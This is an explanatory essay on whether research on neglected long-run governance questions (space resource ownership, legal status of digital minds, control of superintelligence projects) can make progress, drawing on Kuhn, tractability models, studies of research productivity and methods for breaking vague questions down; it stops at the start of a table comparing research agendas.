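# How much progress can be made on long-run governance questions that have little research behind them

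## What these questions are and what it means for a field to lack a paradigm

Long-run governance questions are about which rules, institutions or agreements should shape the far future, or a world that new technology has transformed. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and forecasters can all contribute, but very few of them work on such questions full time. The questions belong to a wider area of research, often called macrostrategy, into which large issues matter most for humanity's long-run future and how to approach them. People also use other names for it, according to *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Much of the work happens at small nonprofits. Two research centres known for it, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, have shut down.

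People disagree about whether more research of this kind would achieve much. They differ partly on how hard the questions are and partly on what would count as an achievement.

### Three open questions

One of these questions is who may own what lies beyond Earth. The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, bars states from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by any means. But states disagree on whether a company that mines ice on the Moon and sells it has appropriated anything. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), written by the chairs of a United Nations working group, puts the clauses that lack a common understanding in a separate part. That part includes a clause under which extraction would not inherently count as appropriation, along with possible future work on ownership rights and on sharing the benefits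 among states. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that the extraction clause was still there in the next version. At the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, in April 2026, Freeland reported that the group hoped for consensus by 2027. A delegate citing US space policy told the same session that the world needs no further binding agreements on the fundamentals.

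All of that concerns activity that may be only decades away. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* raises the longer-run question of whether to set rules now about who may claim regions far beyond the solar system. It raises the question this early because self-replicating probes, launched in one short burst, might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. Whoever launched them could fix the ownership and political order of those places for an extremely long time. This would be an example of lock-in, meaning a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse. The guide estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, but fewer than five study it with the very long run in mind, and their combined effort may come to one full-time job. Those figures may date from 2022.

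Another question is whether the law should treat digital minds purely as property, or whether they could hold rights or duties. Digital minds are AI systems that might have experiences or might matter morally for some other reason. Mistakes in either direction could be serious. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* describes one future in which people unknowingly force beings that can suffer into servitude, and another in which people free dangerous machines out of concern for feelings the machines do not have. Expert opinion offers little guidance. In a 2020 survey of more than a thousand professional philosophers, under 1% accepted that any AI system of the time was conscious, but nearly 40% leaned towards thinking that some future system would be, while about 27% leaned the other way.

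As of early 2024, 80,000 Hours knew of perhaps a few dozen people working on the most important parts of this topic. Interest has grown since then. *Digital minds in 2025*, a newsletter's review of the year, describes a niche topic that more researchers, AI developers and funders had begun to take seriously. The governance side is still tiny. *Digital minds governance*, a report on interviews with 29 experts between February and April 2026, says the subject "barely exists as a field" and that a motivated newcomer can get close to its frontier in months.

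The remaining example is who should control a project that builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, a small research group that studies the consequences of very fast AI progress, explains why this question matters beyond the company. Suppose a project builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) and can make it obey. The project must then decide whom the AGI should obey. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, at least where the written rules are unclear or need changing. If the AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, that board may end up running a world government in practice, without anyone having planned one.

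Forethought has compared the main candidates: a project led by the UN, one under a single government, private companies, and a coalition of states. It leans towards a coalition of democracies, with explicitly interim arrangements and with benefits and reassurances for the countries left out. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) works through a design for such a project, though its author says he has no current plans to continue the research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) instead assumes that a single government is in control, offers no view on whether that is likely or wise, and describes seven measures that could make it less dangerous.

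There seems to be no count of the people who research control of a superintelligence project. The closest figure is 80,000 Hours' guess that "probably only dozens" of people do any kind of dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI, so presumably fewer concentrate on this question.

### Kuhn's stage before a paradigm

The standard description of research without a paradigm comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who used the study of light and electricity as his cases. In *The Route to Normal Science* (1962), a chapter of his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used the word paradigm for a past achievement that a whole research community takes as its model. The achievement has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches, and it has to leave them plenty to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*,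 it gives researchers new puzzles, ways of attacking them, and a standard for judging proposed solutions. More broadly, a field has a paradigm when its members share problems, methods and standards, and can therefore build on one another's work.

Before Newton, people who studied light had no shared paradigm. One school thought that light was particles coming off bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others thought that something coming out of the eye interacted with that medium. Each school stressed the observations that its own theory explained best, and either explained the rest with ad hoc additions or left them for later. Because writers had no common body of belief to take for granted, each started again from the foundations and wrote about as much to answer the other schools as to explain nature. Kuhn insisted that these people were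 scientists, but he judged the net result of their work to be "something less than science".

The disagreement extended to which facts to collect. Kuhn argued that without a paradigm, every fact that might bear on a subject seems about as relevant as any other, so people collect whatever is readily available. Seventeenth-century compilers of facts about heat recorded both the heating of mixtures, which later proved revealing, and the warmth of dung heaps, which was too complicated for anyone to use for a long time. Almost none of the early compilers of facts about electricity mentioned that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. They thought the bounce was a mechanical effect, when it was actually electrical repulsion.

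Electricity also shows how this stage can end. In the early eighteenth century there were nearly as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some experimenters thought it was a fluid and tried to bottle it, which led them to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar won over most of the field, even though his theory never quite accounted for why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians could then stop going over the fundamentals and take on narrower, more exact work.

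Much of this may not carry over to governance. Kuhn thought it an open question which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm, and he suspected that early disagreements might fade to such a degree only in the sciences. He also treated specialist journals and societies as a usual sign that a science had found its first paradigm, but made an exception for fields such as law and medicine, which exist to meet an outside need. Space law, for example, has institutes, hundreds of specialists and a UN committee, but states still disagree on whether mining is appropriation. Governance also has no obvious counterpart to the Leyden jar, a single striking result that every school would feel obliged to explain.

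Researchers on AI and the long-run future now call a field pre-paradigmatic when it does not yet have shared problems, methods and standards. The word is especially common in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, where many use it without much thought of Kuhn's theory of paradigms. They are often annoyed that readers frequently have to rely on the author's name and school to judge what a new paper adds. In a mature field, a trained reader can tell what it adds without knowing who wrote it.

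The word can also conflate a lack of resources with a lack of agreement on what a good answer looks like. *Digital minds governance* lists the absence of "clear paradigms" alongside a shortage of jobs, organisations and trained people. Funders can fix that shortage, but they cannot buy agreement. The early electricians had instruments and experiments, and most of them read each other's work, but they still had no paradigm. The prefix "pre-" is also a little optimistic, since it implies that a paradigm is coming.

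### Tractability

People who want to compare problems often use a framework with three factors, called importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on a forum for people who try to do good cost-effectively, defines each factor as a ratio:

- Importance = benefit gained ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
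- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources

Multiplying the three together cancels the percentage solved and the percentage increase, leaving the benefit per extra unit of resources. The unit can be a dollar or an hour of a researcher's time.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a full solution is worth 1,000 units of benefit, so each percentage point solved is worth 10. Ten researchers work on the problem, and doubling their number would solve 5% of it, or 0.05 percentage points for each 1% increase in researchers. An eleventh researcher is a 10% increase and so adds 10 × 0.05 × 10 = 5 units. If 500 people already worked on the problem and nothing else changed, one more would be a 0.2% increase and would add 0.1 units.

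A commenter on the post expresses the same result using calculus. Let R be the resources already in use, u(R) the benefit they bring, and U the benefit of a full solution. Importance is U, tractability is u′(R) × R ÷ U, and neglectedness is 1 ÷ R. Their product is u′(R), the benefit of the next unit of resources.

The framework is easy to misuse on questions like these because neglectedness depends heavily on how broadly someone defines the problem. One more person increases the field by about 0.2% if it includes all 400 to 500 people in space governance, and by at least 20% if it includes only the handful who think about the very long run. Either definition is fine as long as the same one is used to estimate importance and tractability. Combining the small headcount with the stakes of space governance as a whole would make the case look far stronger than it is.

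Tractability is usually measured as the share of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it. This works neatly if returns are logarithmic, because each doubling then brings the same expected progress. For a pre-paradigmatic question, the harder part is defining "percentage of the problem solved". The term cancels when the factors are multiplied together, but anyone who estimates them one at a time has to put a number on it. It is unclear, for example, what it would mean to be 30% of the way to knowing who should own another solar system.

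### What counts as progress

These questions seem less hopeless if we count more than a settled answer as progress. Researchers can turn a confused question into a clearer one, and someone who has to act, such as a legislator or a company's board, can make a better decision than they would have otherwise. Either can happen while the original question stays open, and digital minds are a good example.

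Nobody has settled whether an AI system could be conscious, but the question of moral status is clearer than it was. 80,000 Hours splits it into what characteristics would give a digital mind moral status, whether a digital mind can have them, and how anyone could tell that a given system does. People who agree on one of these questions can now see that they disagree on another. *Digital minds governance* asks instead what society should do "given radical uncertainty" about consciousness. Historians and political scientists could at least start on a question that follows from this, which is whether the effects of a policy passed now would fade over time or become locked in.

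As for better decisions, legislators in several US states have introduced bills that would ban legal personhood, rights and responsibilities for AI systems, and some of the bills would declare that AI systems cannot be conscious. The interviewers discussed these bills with 27 of their experts. The experts generally agreed that current AI systems should not have rights, but all 27 had concerns about the bills. Some thought that a ban on personhood might be premature and hinder mutually beneficial trade. Others thought that governments should not legislate on a scientific question. Neither objection depends on knowing whether any machine is conscious, and a legislator who accepted the second would have a reason to remove the clause on consciousness from the bill.

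This is evidence of better advice, but not yet of better law. The interviewers chose people they expected to have useful views, many of whom doubted that the bills would have much effect, and the report does not describe any legislator changing course. Still, the advice was available in 2026, when there was no theory of consciousness.

### Where opinions divide

Some people are optimistic because nobody knows how hard these questions are, so a little early work could achieve a lot. Others are hopeful about scoping, which means breaking a vague question into smaller ones that a researcher can start on and finish. Doubters reply that even good research may not show which laws or company practices to push for, and some of them call the questions wicked problems, meaning that people disagree even about how to state them. People also disagree about timing: some want the work done now, while others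 would postpone it because they expect later researchers, human or AI, to be better placed to do it.

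## The case that problems of unknown difficulty repay early work

The optimistic case is that we don't know how hard these questions are. Nobody knows, for example, whether working out who may claim another solar system would take a few researchers a year or thousands of researchers a century. If a question might be fairly easy and hardly anyone has tried to answer it, a small amount of early work has a real chance of answering it.

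### A model of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt modelled this idea in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). The model covers problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even roughly, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can estimate its cost fairly well. The model is for one-off problems, where nearly all the effort goes into finding the answer for the first time. Cotton-Barratt thought it might apply to attempts at political change as well as research.

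In the model, a problem is entirely unsolved until people have spent D resources on it, and completely solved after that. D is the problem's difficulty, which people don't know even to an order of magnitude. As a rough test for this kind of ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that they should put no more than a 30% chance on D lying between X and 10X, whatever number X is.

A belief this vague is easiest to draw on a logarithmic scale, where 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. It would probably look like a low, smooth hump. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a flat box that runs from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most that the problem could plausibly need. The rest follows in a few steps:

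- The box is ln y − ln x wide. Its area has to be 1, because it represents a probability, so its height is 1 ÷ (ln y − ln x).
- The chance of success by the time people have spent z is the share of the box to the left of z, which is log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x).
- Doubling z always adds log 2 to the top of that fraction, so each doubling adds the same chance of success. These are logarithmic returns.
- If people have spent z without success, D must be larger than z. The part of the box to the left of z drops out, and the rest grows taller until its area is 1 again. The chance that the next unit of resources succeeds is then 1 ÷ (z(ln y − ln z)).

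People who can't even guess at x and y should hold a belief about difficulty that looks the same at every scale. This leads to a power law, which becomes a Pareto distribution after z units of work have failed. The chance that the next unit succeeds is then α/z, where a larger α makes extreme difficulty less likely. Both this formula and the box's divide by z, so an extra year of work matters more when people have done little so far. After a long run of failure, the chance of success per doubling of work rises under the box as the upper limit gets closer, but stays constant under the Pareto version.

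Suppose a question could need anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each order of magnitude equally likely, and researchers have spent 100 without success. At the start, the chance that 100 would be enough was log 10 ÷ log 10,000, or 25%. Three of the four orders of magnitude remain, so spending another 100 researcher-years, which doubles the total, would succeed with probability ln 2 ÷ ln 1,000, or about 10%.

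That assumes the question has an answer. When a commenter raised this, Cotton-Barratt agreed that he should have mentioned it, and recommended multiplying by the current probability that the problem is solvable. Failure lowers that probability. Suppose it was 50% at first. A solvable question had a 75% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 researcher-years, while an unsolvable one was certain to remain so. After 100 researcher-years without a solution, the probability that the question is solvable is 0.375 ÷ (0.375 + 0.5), or about 43%, and the chance of success in the next doubling falls to about 4.3%.

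The same calculation at other points gives these figures:

| Researcher-years spent without success | Chance that the question is solvable | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Average chance per researcher-year in that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3.8% | 0.38% |
| 100 | 43% | 4.3% | 0.043% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 5.0% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 6.0% | 0.0006% |

The chance per doubling creeps up, but each doubling costs as much as all the work before it. A researcher-year spent just after the first 100 is therefore worth about 70 times as much as one spent just after the first 10,000. (How to divide effort between now and later is a separate dispute.)

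Two of the inputs are awkward for long-run governance. Below x the chance of success is zero, and a topic with fewer than five researchers, such as the very long-run side of space governance, may not have reached x yet. The value of z is also unclear. Political philosophers have argued for centuries about how anyone comes to own what nobody owned before. z could be in the thousands if their work counts towards the question of other solar systems, but may be a few dozen at most if only work on distant space counts. I don't see anything in the model that settles this.

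### Why most problems may be similarly tractable

In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), Thomas Kwa argued that if returns are logarithmic, tractability (the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve) shouldn't differ wildly between problems. He was answering people who accept that one problem is 300 times larger than another but suspect that it is also 100 times less tractable.

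Kwa takes a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources as his baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. He thinks most problems that are solvable in theory would have a better chance than that with a thousand times the resources. For example, he wrote that humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony. One doubling would nearly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and large, neglected problems that tractable are rare. Most problems should therefore have between about a 1% and a 100% chance of success per doubling.

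In the box model, difficulty alone lowers the chance of solving a question to 1% per doubling of effort only if the upper limit y is 2^100 times the effort so far, a range of about 30 orders of magnitude. Hardly anyone is that unsure how many researcher-years a question needs. But a 10% chance that the question is solvable, combined with an ordinary 10% chance per doubling if it is, also gives 1%. So people who think long-run governance is hopeless probably doubt that its questions have answers, or that anyone knows how to look for them.

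Some of the similarity may come from how people define problems. One commenter pointed out that we don't normally describe global undernourishment as more than 90% solved, even though fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. People tend to define a problem so that most of it is still unsolved, but not so broadly that progress looks impossible. This makes estimates of tractability cluster together, however much the problems themselves differ.

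Kwa allows for exceptions. Some problems are linear, such as clearing a pile of rubbish from a back garden, where each extra payment removes about as much as the last. Others may be impossible to solve, as teleportation is if the laws of physics forbid it. For others, nobody has a plan of attack, and Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that time travel, teleportation and antigravity were "not important problems because we do not have an attack".

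Long-run governance research doesn't look linear, although some related work does, such as briefing one more legislature. Whether it is insoluble depends on the goal. There may be no division of distant space that everyone would accept as fair, and perhaps no rule made today could bind the people who eventually live there. But a legislator deciding on a bill about digital minds can almost certainly make a better or worse choice, so research that aims to improve such decisions largely avoids the exception for insoluble problems.

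The lack of a plan is a more serious worry, and it affects some questions more than others. Researchers studying who should control a superintelligence project can list the candidates and ask how each would fail, as Forethought has done. The next step is much less clear for someone studying who should own other solar systems.

AI alignment may be a useful comparison. A commenter on Kwa's post estimated that 20 people working half-time for five years had put in about 100,000 hours without agreeing on a solution. The commenter took the lack of a paradigm as a sign that the problem was especially hard. That may be right, but 100,000 hours is only about 50 full-time researcher-years. In the example above, that much work without success would lower the chance that the question is solvable only from 50% to about 45%.

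### Objections to using the model for governance

The logarithmic curve describes what to believe when you know almost nothing, but people often know more. One commenter, who liked Kwa's argument, called it "essentially an ignorance prior" and gave the COVID vaccine as a case where it fails. Nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when the disease emerged, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million was obviously not going to vaccinate billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might.

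Governance has costs like these too. One good lawyer might find the right rule for lunar mining in a year, but getting states to agree on it takes many rounds of negotiation. The model is more plausible for researching the rule than for negotiating the treaty. The commenter added that early work can attract later spending, which may restore roughly logarithmic returns. That helps only if someone is likely to provide the money.

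Two other commenters disagreed about a student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem and failed. One thought the next 100 hours must have more than a 1% chance of success, because the student might find some trick. The other thought less than 1% was reasonable if the student had tried every available tool and couldn't learn any new ones. Researchers on digital minds and AI projects are in a better position than researchers on distant space, because new AI systems, bills and proposals give them much more to learn from.

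Another objection is that people rarely solve governance problems all at once. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt replies by modelling a whole field of separate problems. He assumes that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery matters far more than the rest. There are then about as many problems between difficulty 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000, but the second group takes ten times as much work. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, the field as a whole has roughly logarithmic returns, even though each problem is all or nothing.

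The result doesn't depend much on researchers choosing problems well. In one of his simulations, they work on 100 equally valuable problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the one before. Under exactly logarithmic returns, the value of extra work would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort. In the simulation it falls by a factor of about 1.4, or by a factor of 1.9 with 200 problems spread over a wider range of difficulty.

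Some evidence from real fields supports the pattern. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the US followed a similar pattern. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, has said it tends to think of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, though it used a different curve for the charity evaluator GiveWell.

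These assumptions may not hold for long-run governance. Getting control of superintelligence right could matter far more than everything else in the field, and in such cases Cotton-Barratt recommends returning to the single-problem model. He also warns that the approximation can fail at the very beginning of a field, and most of these questions are at that stage.

Progress is also hard to measure. In an illustrative calculation for medicine, Cotton-Barratt supposes that research spending rises by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life per decade, so each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months. Governance researchers have no comparable measure. They might pass the threshold D without noticing, because they don't agree on what a good answer looks like. A lack of visible success would then be weaker evidence that the question is unsolvable, but nobody would benefit from the answer either.

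### Neglect as a sign of difficulty

Perhaps few people work on these questions because others looked into them and sensibly gave up. A commenter on Kwa's post argued that very neglected problems are often unusually intractable, sometimes for reasons that aren't obvious from outside. For example, a funder might have a brilliant plan to reduce air pollution in China but be unable to spend the money because of rules on foreign funding. The same commenter had considered adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations to give to. People might eventually start some if funding were available, but the commenter doubted that returns would be logarithmic in the meantime.

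Suppose, in the example, that neglect is twice as likely for an unsolvable question as for a solvable one. The initial 50% chance that the question is solvable then falls to 33%, and to 27% after 100 failed researcher-years. The next doubling of work has a 2.7% chance of success instead of 4.3%. But if one field has had a tenth as much work as another, an extra researcher-year is a tenfold larger proportional increase. To cancel that advantage, neglect would have to be about 17 times as likely for unsolvable questions as for solvable ones.

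The neglect of these questions seems unlikely to be evidence that strong of their difficulty, because there are other good explanations for it. People in the far future can't pay for research or vote for it, and some of the questions were barely practical until recently. Interest in digital minds grew as AI improved, which suggests that many researchers had stayed away because the topic seemed remote. It would be more worrying if capable people had worked on a question for years and left because they were stuck. A shortage of organisations is a separate problem, since it limits how fast a field can use money even if its questions are easy.

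### When failure could mean a bad idea or a hard problem

In Cotton-Barratt's model, people who fail learn only that the problem needs more work than they have done. In practice they may also have chosen a bad approach. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models a solver who can't tell which has happened. The solver divides effort among approaches and can come up with another at any time for a fixed cost. Valid approaches eventually work, sooner if the problem is easy, while flawed ones never do. The solver doesn't know which approaches are valid or how hard the problem is.

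A solver who doesn't know how hard a problem is does best to return to earlier approaches, whereas one who knew would work on each approach for a fixed time and then drop it for good. In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach starts with a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06, then on the second until 2.12, then on both until 2.25, and only then starts a third.

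The reason is that failure on the second approach changes how the solver interprets the first failure. With the example's numbers in Wu's formulas, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 60% to 69% while the second approach is failing. The probability that the first approach is valid also rises, from 41% to 43%, because it now seems more likely that the solver hadn't given it enough time. As the failures add up, the solver spends longer on each approach before trying a new one.

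If hard problems only take longer to solve, the solver never stops generating new approaches, even if they wouldn't have started had they known the problem was hard. If hard problems are impossible, the solver gives up after a finite number of approaches.

For governance, this is a reason to keep good records of rejected ideas. Suppose researchers drop the idea of a UN-led superintelligence project because the early designs look unworkable, then find that designs for a coalition of democracies fail just as badly. They should reconsider the UN, since any such project may be hard to design.

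Wu also considers an investor who can't see which approaches an entrepreneur is pursuing and pays the entrepreneur a share of the value of success. The entrepreneur does all the work of thinking of new approaches but gets only part of the reward, and so tries too few. Funders of a field with no agreed methods could have the same problem with their researchers.

The model fits work done on paper better than policies that people try. Wu notes that a badly implemented policy could make later policies less effective, and leaves this for future research. A failed law can also be difficult to repeal, whereas a solver in the model can drop an approach without penalty.

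### Whether small and young fields progress faster

If early work is so valuable, we might expect small or young fields to progress faster than large, mature ones. There is some evidence on this, but none of it is about governance. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields and with its square root in new ones, so quadrupling the total in a new field doubled the number of first-rate contributors. The value of adding people therefore falls more slowly in new fields, which is encouraging, although Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well such counts reflect progress.

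Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analyzed a much larger dataset of about 90.6 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations between them. They compared years in which a field published few papers with years in which it published many. One of their measures was disruption, which is positive when later papers tend to cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. They estimated from a fitted curve that 49% of papers have positive disruption in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, compared with 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000.

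The most-cited papers also became harder to displace. The correlation between one year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 when the field had 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 when it had 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on famous papers, and that new ideas stop each other from spreading when they arrive too quickly.

Chu and Evans can't rule out causes other than field size. The main alternative, which they discuss in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, is that new fields explore until they settle on a productive set of central works, which then helps them grow. Chu and Evans did find an effect of size beyond the effect of time. But a low disruption score can also mean that researchers are building on one another's work, as they can once they share a paradigm. The people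 who studied light before Newton rarely built on one another's work, and this didn't make them progress faster. The study is better evidence that new ideas can get noticed in a small field than that small fields solve more problems.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity more directly, dividing the growth that research produces by the effective number of researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the US economy, the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues reports that research effort rose 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Research productivity also declined for crop yields and in most of the firms they studied.

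This fits the idea that early discoveries take less effort, but Bloom and colleagues set a demanding standard for constant productivity. They count an idea as a constant percentage improvement, so by their measure a field that improves by the same absolute amount each year has falling productivity, even if its number of researchers stays the same.

In a later study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that ideas are the problem. They followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose on average, while the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. The growth that patents didn't account for fell. An earlier version of the paper (2025) also reports little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents, which makes it less likely that firms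 are simply patenting weaker ideas. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, attributes slower growth to markets that have become worse at turning new technology into productivity. If that is right, the falling productivity of large, mature fields is much weaker evidence for moving researchers into neglected ones.

Even in the data Bloom and colleagues used, the earliest work wasn't always the most productive. Productivity in two categories of cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later. A new governance field might follow the same path, with its first researchers mostly making the questions easier for later researchers.

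## The case that vague questions become workable once they are broken down

Making a question easier for later researchers is a job in its own right, and some people think it is the job long-run governance needs most. In their view, the questions look hopeless mainly because nobody has broken them into smaller ones.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, is one of these people. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* (MacAskill, 2025), he lists six areas that need work, including deep space, AI rights and the governance of projects to build superintelligence. He describes his suggestions as closer to a "proof of concept" than finished proposals, and hopes further work will take them "from inchoate to tractable".

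Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the funder Open Philanthropy, also argued in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) that well-reasoned best guesses at certain questions would let people get much more done and spend much more money productively. He found most of these questions "vague, open-ended, and generally intimidating".

Neither of them thinks the questions are easy. But if much of the difficulty is working out what to ask, people who judge a question before anyone has scoped it will tend to underestimate how tractable it is.

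### Disentanglement research

Carrick Flynn named this kind of work "disentanglement research" when he was recruiting researchers for the Future of Humanity Institute and managing its AI strategy programme. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017) defines it as untangling ideas and questions in a pre-paradigmatic area. Flynn called the name a "squishy made-up term" for that one post, but the EA Forum now has a topic page titled *Disentanglement research*.

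Flynn thought the lack of this work was holding back the whole field. Once a few people had broken the big questions into smaller ones, other researchers could study those with ordinary methods. Their answers would show which policies to pursue, and many more people could then work on those policies. A little early progress might therefore create work for dozens or hundreds of others.

He couldn't explain how to do it, though. He compared the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work to a great novel, which he could appreciate without knowing how anyone writes one. The skill didn't seem to correlate with other talents, and the only good sign that someone had it was that they had already done it well. He advised newcomers to read around the area, find a topic and "do magic".

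Two colleagues who read his draft were more specific. Jade Leung suggested outputs a researcher could produce, such as a model of one part of AI strategy showing how its variables are linked, or a future scenario broken into hypotheses that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. Ben Garfinkel suggested sorting the ways AI might develop, from steady improvement to a sudden jump. People could then say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. At the time they often couldn't, partly because terms such as "AGI" were too vague.

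Other early readers doubted that disentanglement was so central. They disagreed with Flynn mainly about how many well-defined questions were still unanswered, and how much answering them would advance the field. Another reader told Flynn that disentanglement research itself needed disentangling. Flynn has since marked the post "No longer endorsed", so it is better evidence of how the field looked in 2017 than of what he thinks now.

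If disentangling vague questions is a rare and unteachable talent, hiring more researchers won't help much. The optimistic case is stronger if ordinary researchers can learn methods for doing at least some of it.

### Methods for breaking a question down

A vague question often becomes clearer when someone names a decision that depends on it, who will make that decision, and when. In one of Karnofsky's examples, the head of an AI company is at least 95% confident that three more months of affordable scaling would produce a "virtual scientist" able to automate research. The company would need at least another year to be confident of making the system safe, and it doesn't know how close its rivals are. It has to decide whether to go ahead, approach the rivals, or ask the government for help. Karnofsky looked for the best move in a number of situations like this. He noticed that in many of them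 it was both extremely important and extremely difficult to prevent theft of the trained system, a problem that companies can start working on now by improving their security.

Timing can narrow the choice of questions further. *Which questions can't we punt?* recommends that AI strategy researchers favour questions that bear on decisions people must make early in the transition to advanced AI, even over some questions that seem ultimately more important.

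This method fails when no decision is near. No government will allocate other solar systems soon, for example. The nearest real decision is how states interpret the Outer Space Treaty, and MacAskill suggests pushing for a shared understanding that simply seizing resources in space is illegal. International lawyers can work on that, but such an understanding would rule out only one bad answer to the original question. Someone would still have to work out a good way to allocate the resources.

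Another method is to split the question, which helps show where people disagree. For example, Karnofsky replaces "How hard is AI alignment?" with narrower questions, such as how long developers would have to delay to get the probability of a catastrophe below a given level. Putting the parts back together often causes trouble. An Open Philanthropy team built a spreadsheet that combined each country's chance of a decisive lead in AI, how various interventions would affect that chance, and the likely outcomes of such a lead. Karnofsky thought the result was hard to follow and probably brittle, and that people would be right to mock anyone who relied on it for important decisions. The team used it more modestly, to find out which assumptions mattered most and which conclusions held up when the assumptions changed.

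Some parts of a vague question may belong to disciplines that already have methods for studying them. 80,000 Hours' *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline* is meant to help an economist or a historian, for example, find a suitable question. It also links to Karnofsky's list, but says that his questions don't all fit its categories because many are interdisciplinary. Specialists may answer all the parts that belong to their disciplines while nobody takes responsibility for the rest.

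Forecasters have had similar trouble, because a question can sound precise without being any easier to answer. Open Philanthropy commissioned a list of questions for them, hoping for better models of AI progress. According to *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), many are ordinary forecasting questions. Others look like forecasting questions, but nobody could ever determine the correct answer, and still others are really research projects or suggestions for collecting data.

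Researchers can also study a historical analogue, an arrangement that people tried in a similar situation. This shows them practical details they might have missed. They can easily choose a case that supports a conclusion they already hold, so it helps to compare several. Forethought, for example, has published a research note on the UN Charter as well as its study of the satellite organisation Intelsat.

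Sometimes the field doesn't have the right concept yet. Karnofsky and a colleague used the term "AI deployment problem" for an AI company's dilemma over how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are. A name like this lets people discuss many situations at once. But new terms can also multiply without making anything clearer. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists a dozen names for forms of advanced AI. Even "AGI" changes meaning within Forethought's work. Its 2025 study of Intelsat requires AGI to match the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive work, while its 2026 design for an international project also requires AGI to be cheaper than they are. The difference matters because the 2026 design includes a draft treaty with a deadline that depends on when AGI arrives.

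Finally, someone can publish a tentative answer and ask people to criticize it. To find an experiment that would show whether an AI system is safe, Karnofsky would write down a naive one, explain in detail what was wrong with it, and try again. Forethought also invites new researchers to identify where its work is wrong. A definite proposal gives critics something to disagree with, but the author learns little if nobody replies or if all the critics think alike. Readers might also mistake a first attempt for a recommendation.

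### How research agendas compare

Research agendas apply these methods to many questions at once. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) mapped the subject for newcomers when it had hardly any literature. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sorts about 400 questions by how governments might respond to advanced AI. It comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk.

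| Agenda | How it sorts questions | What it offers on them | Whether it takes sides |
|---|---|---|---|
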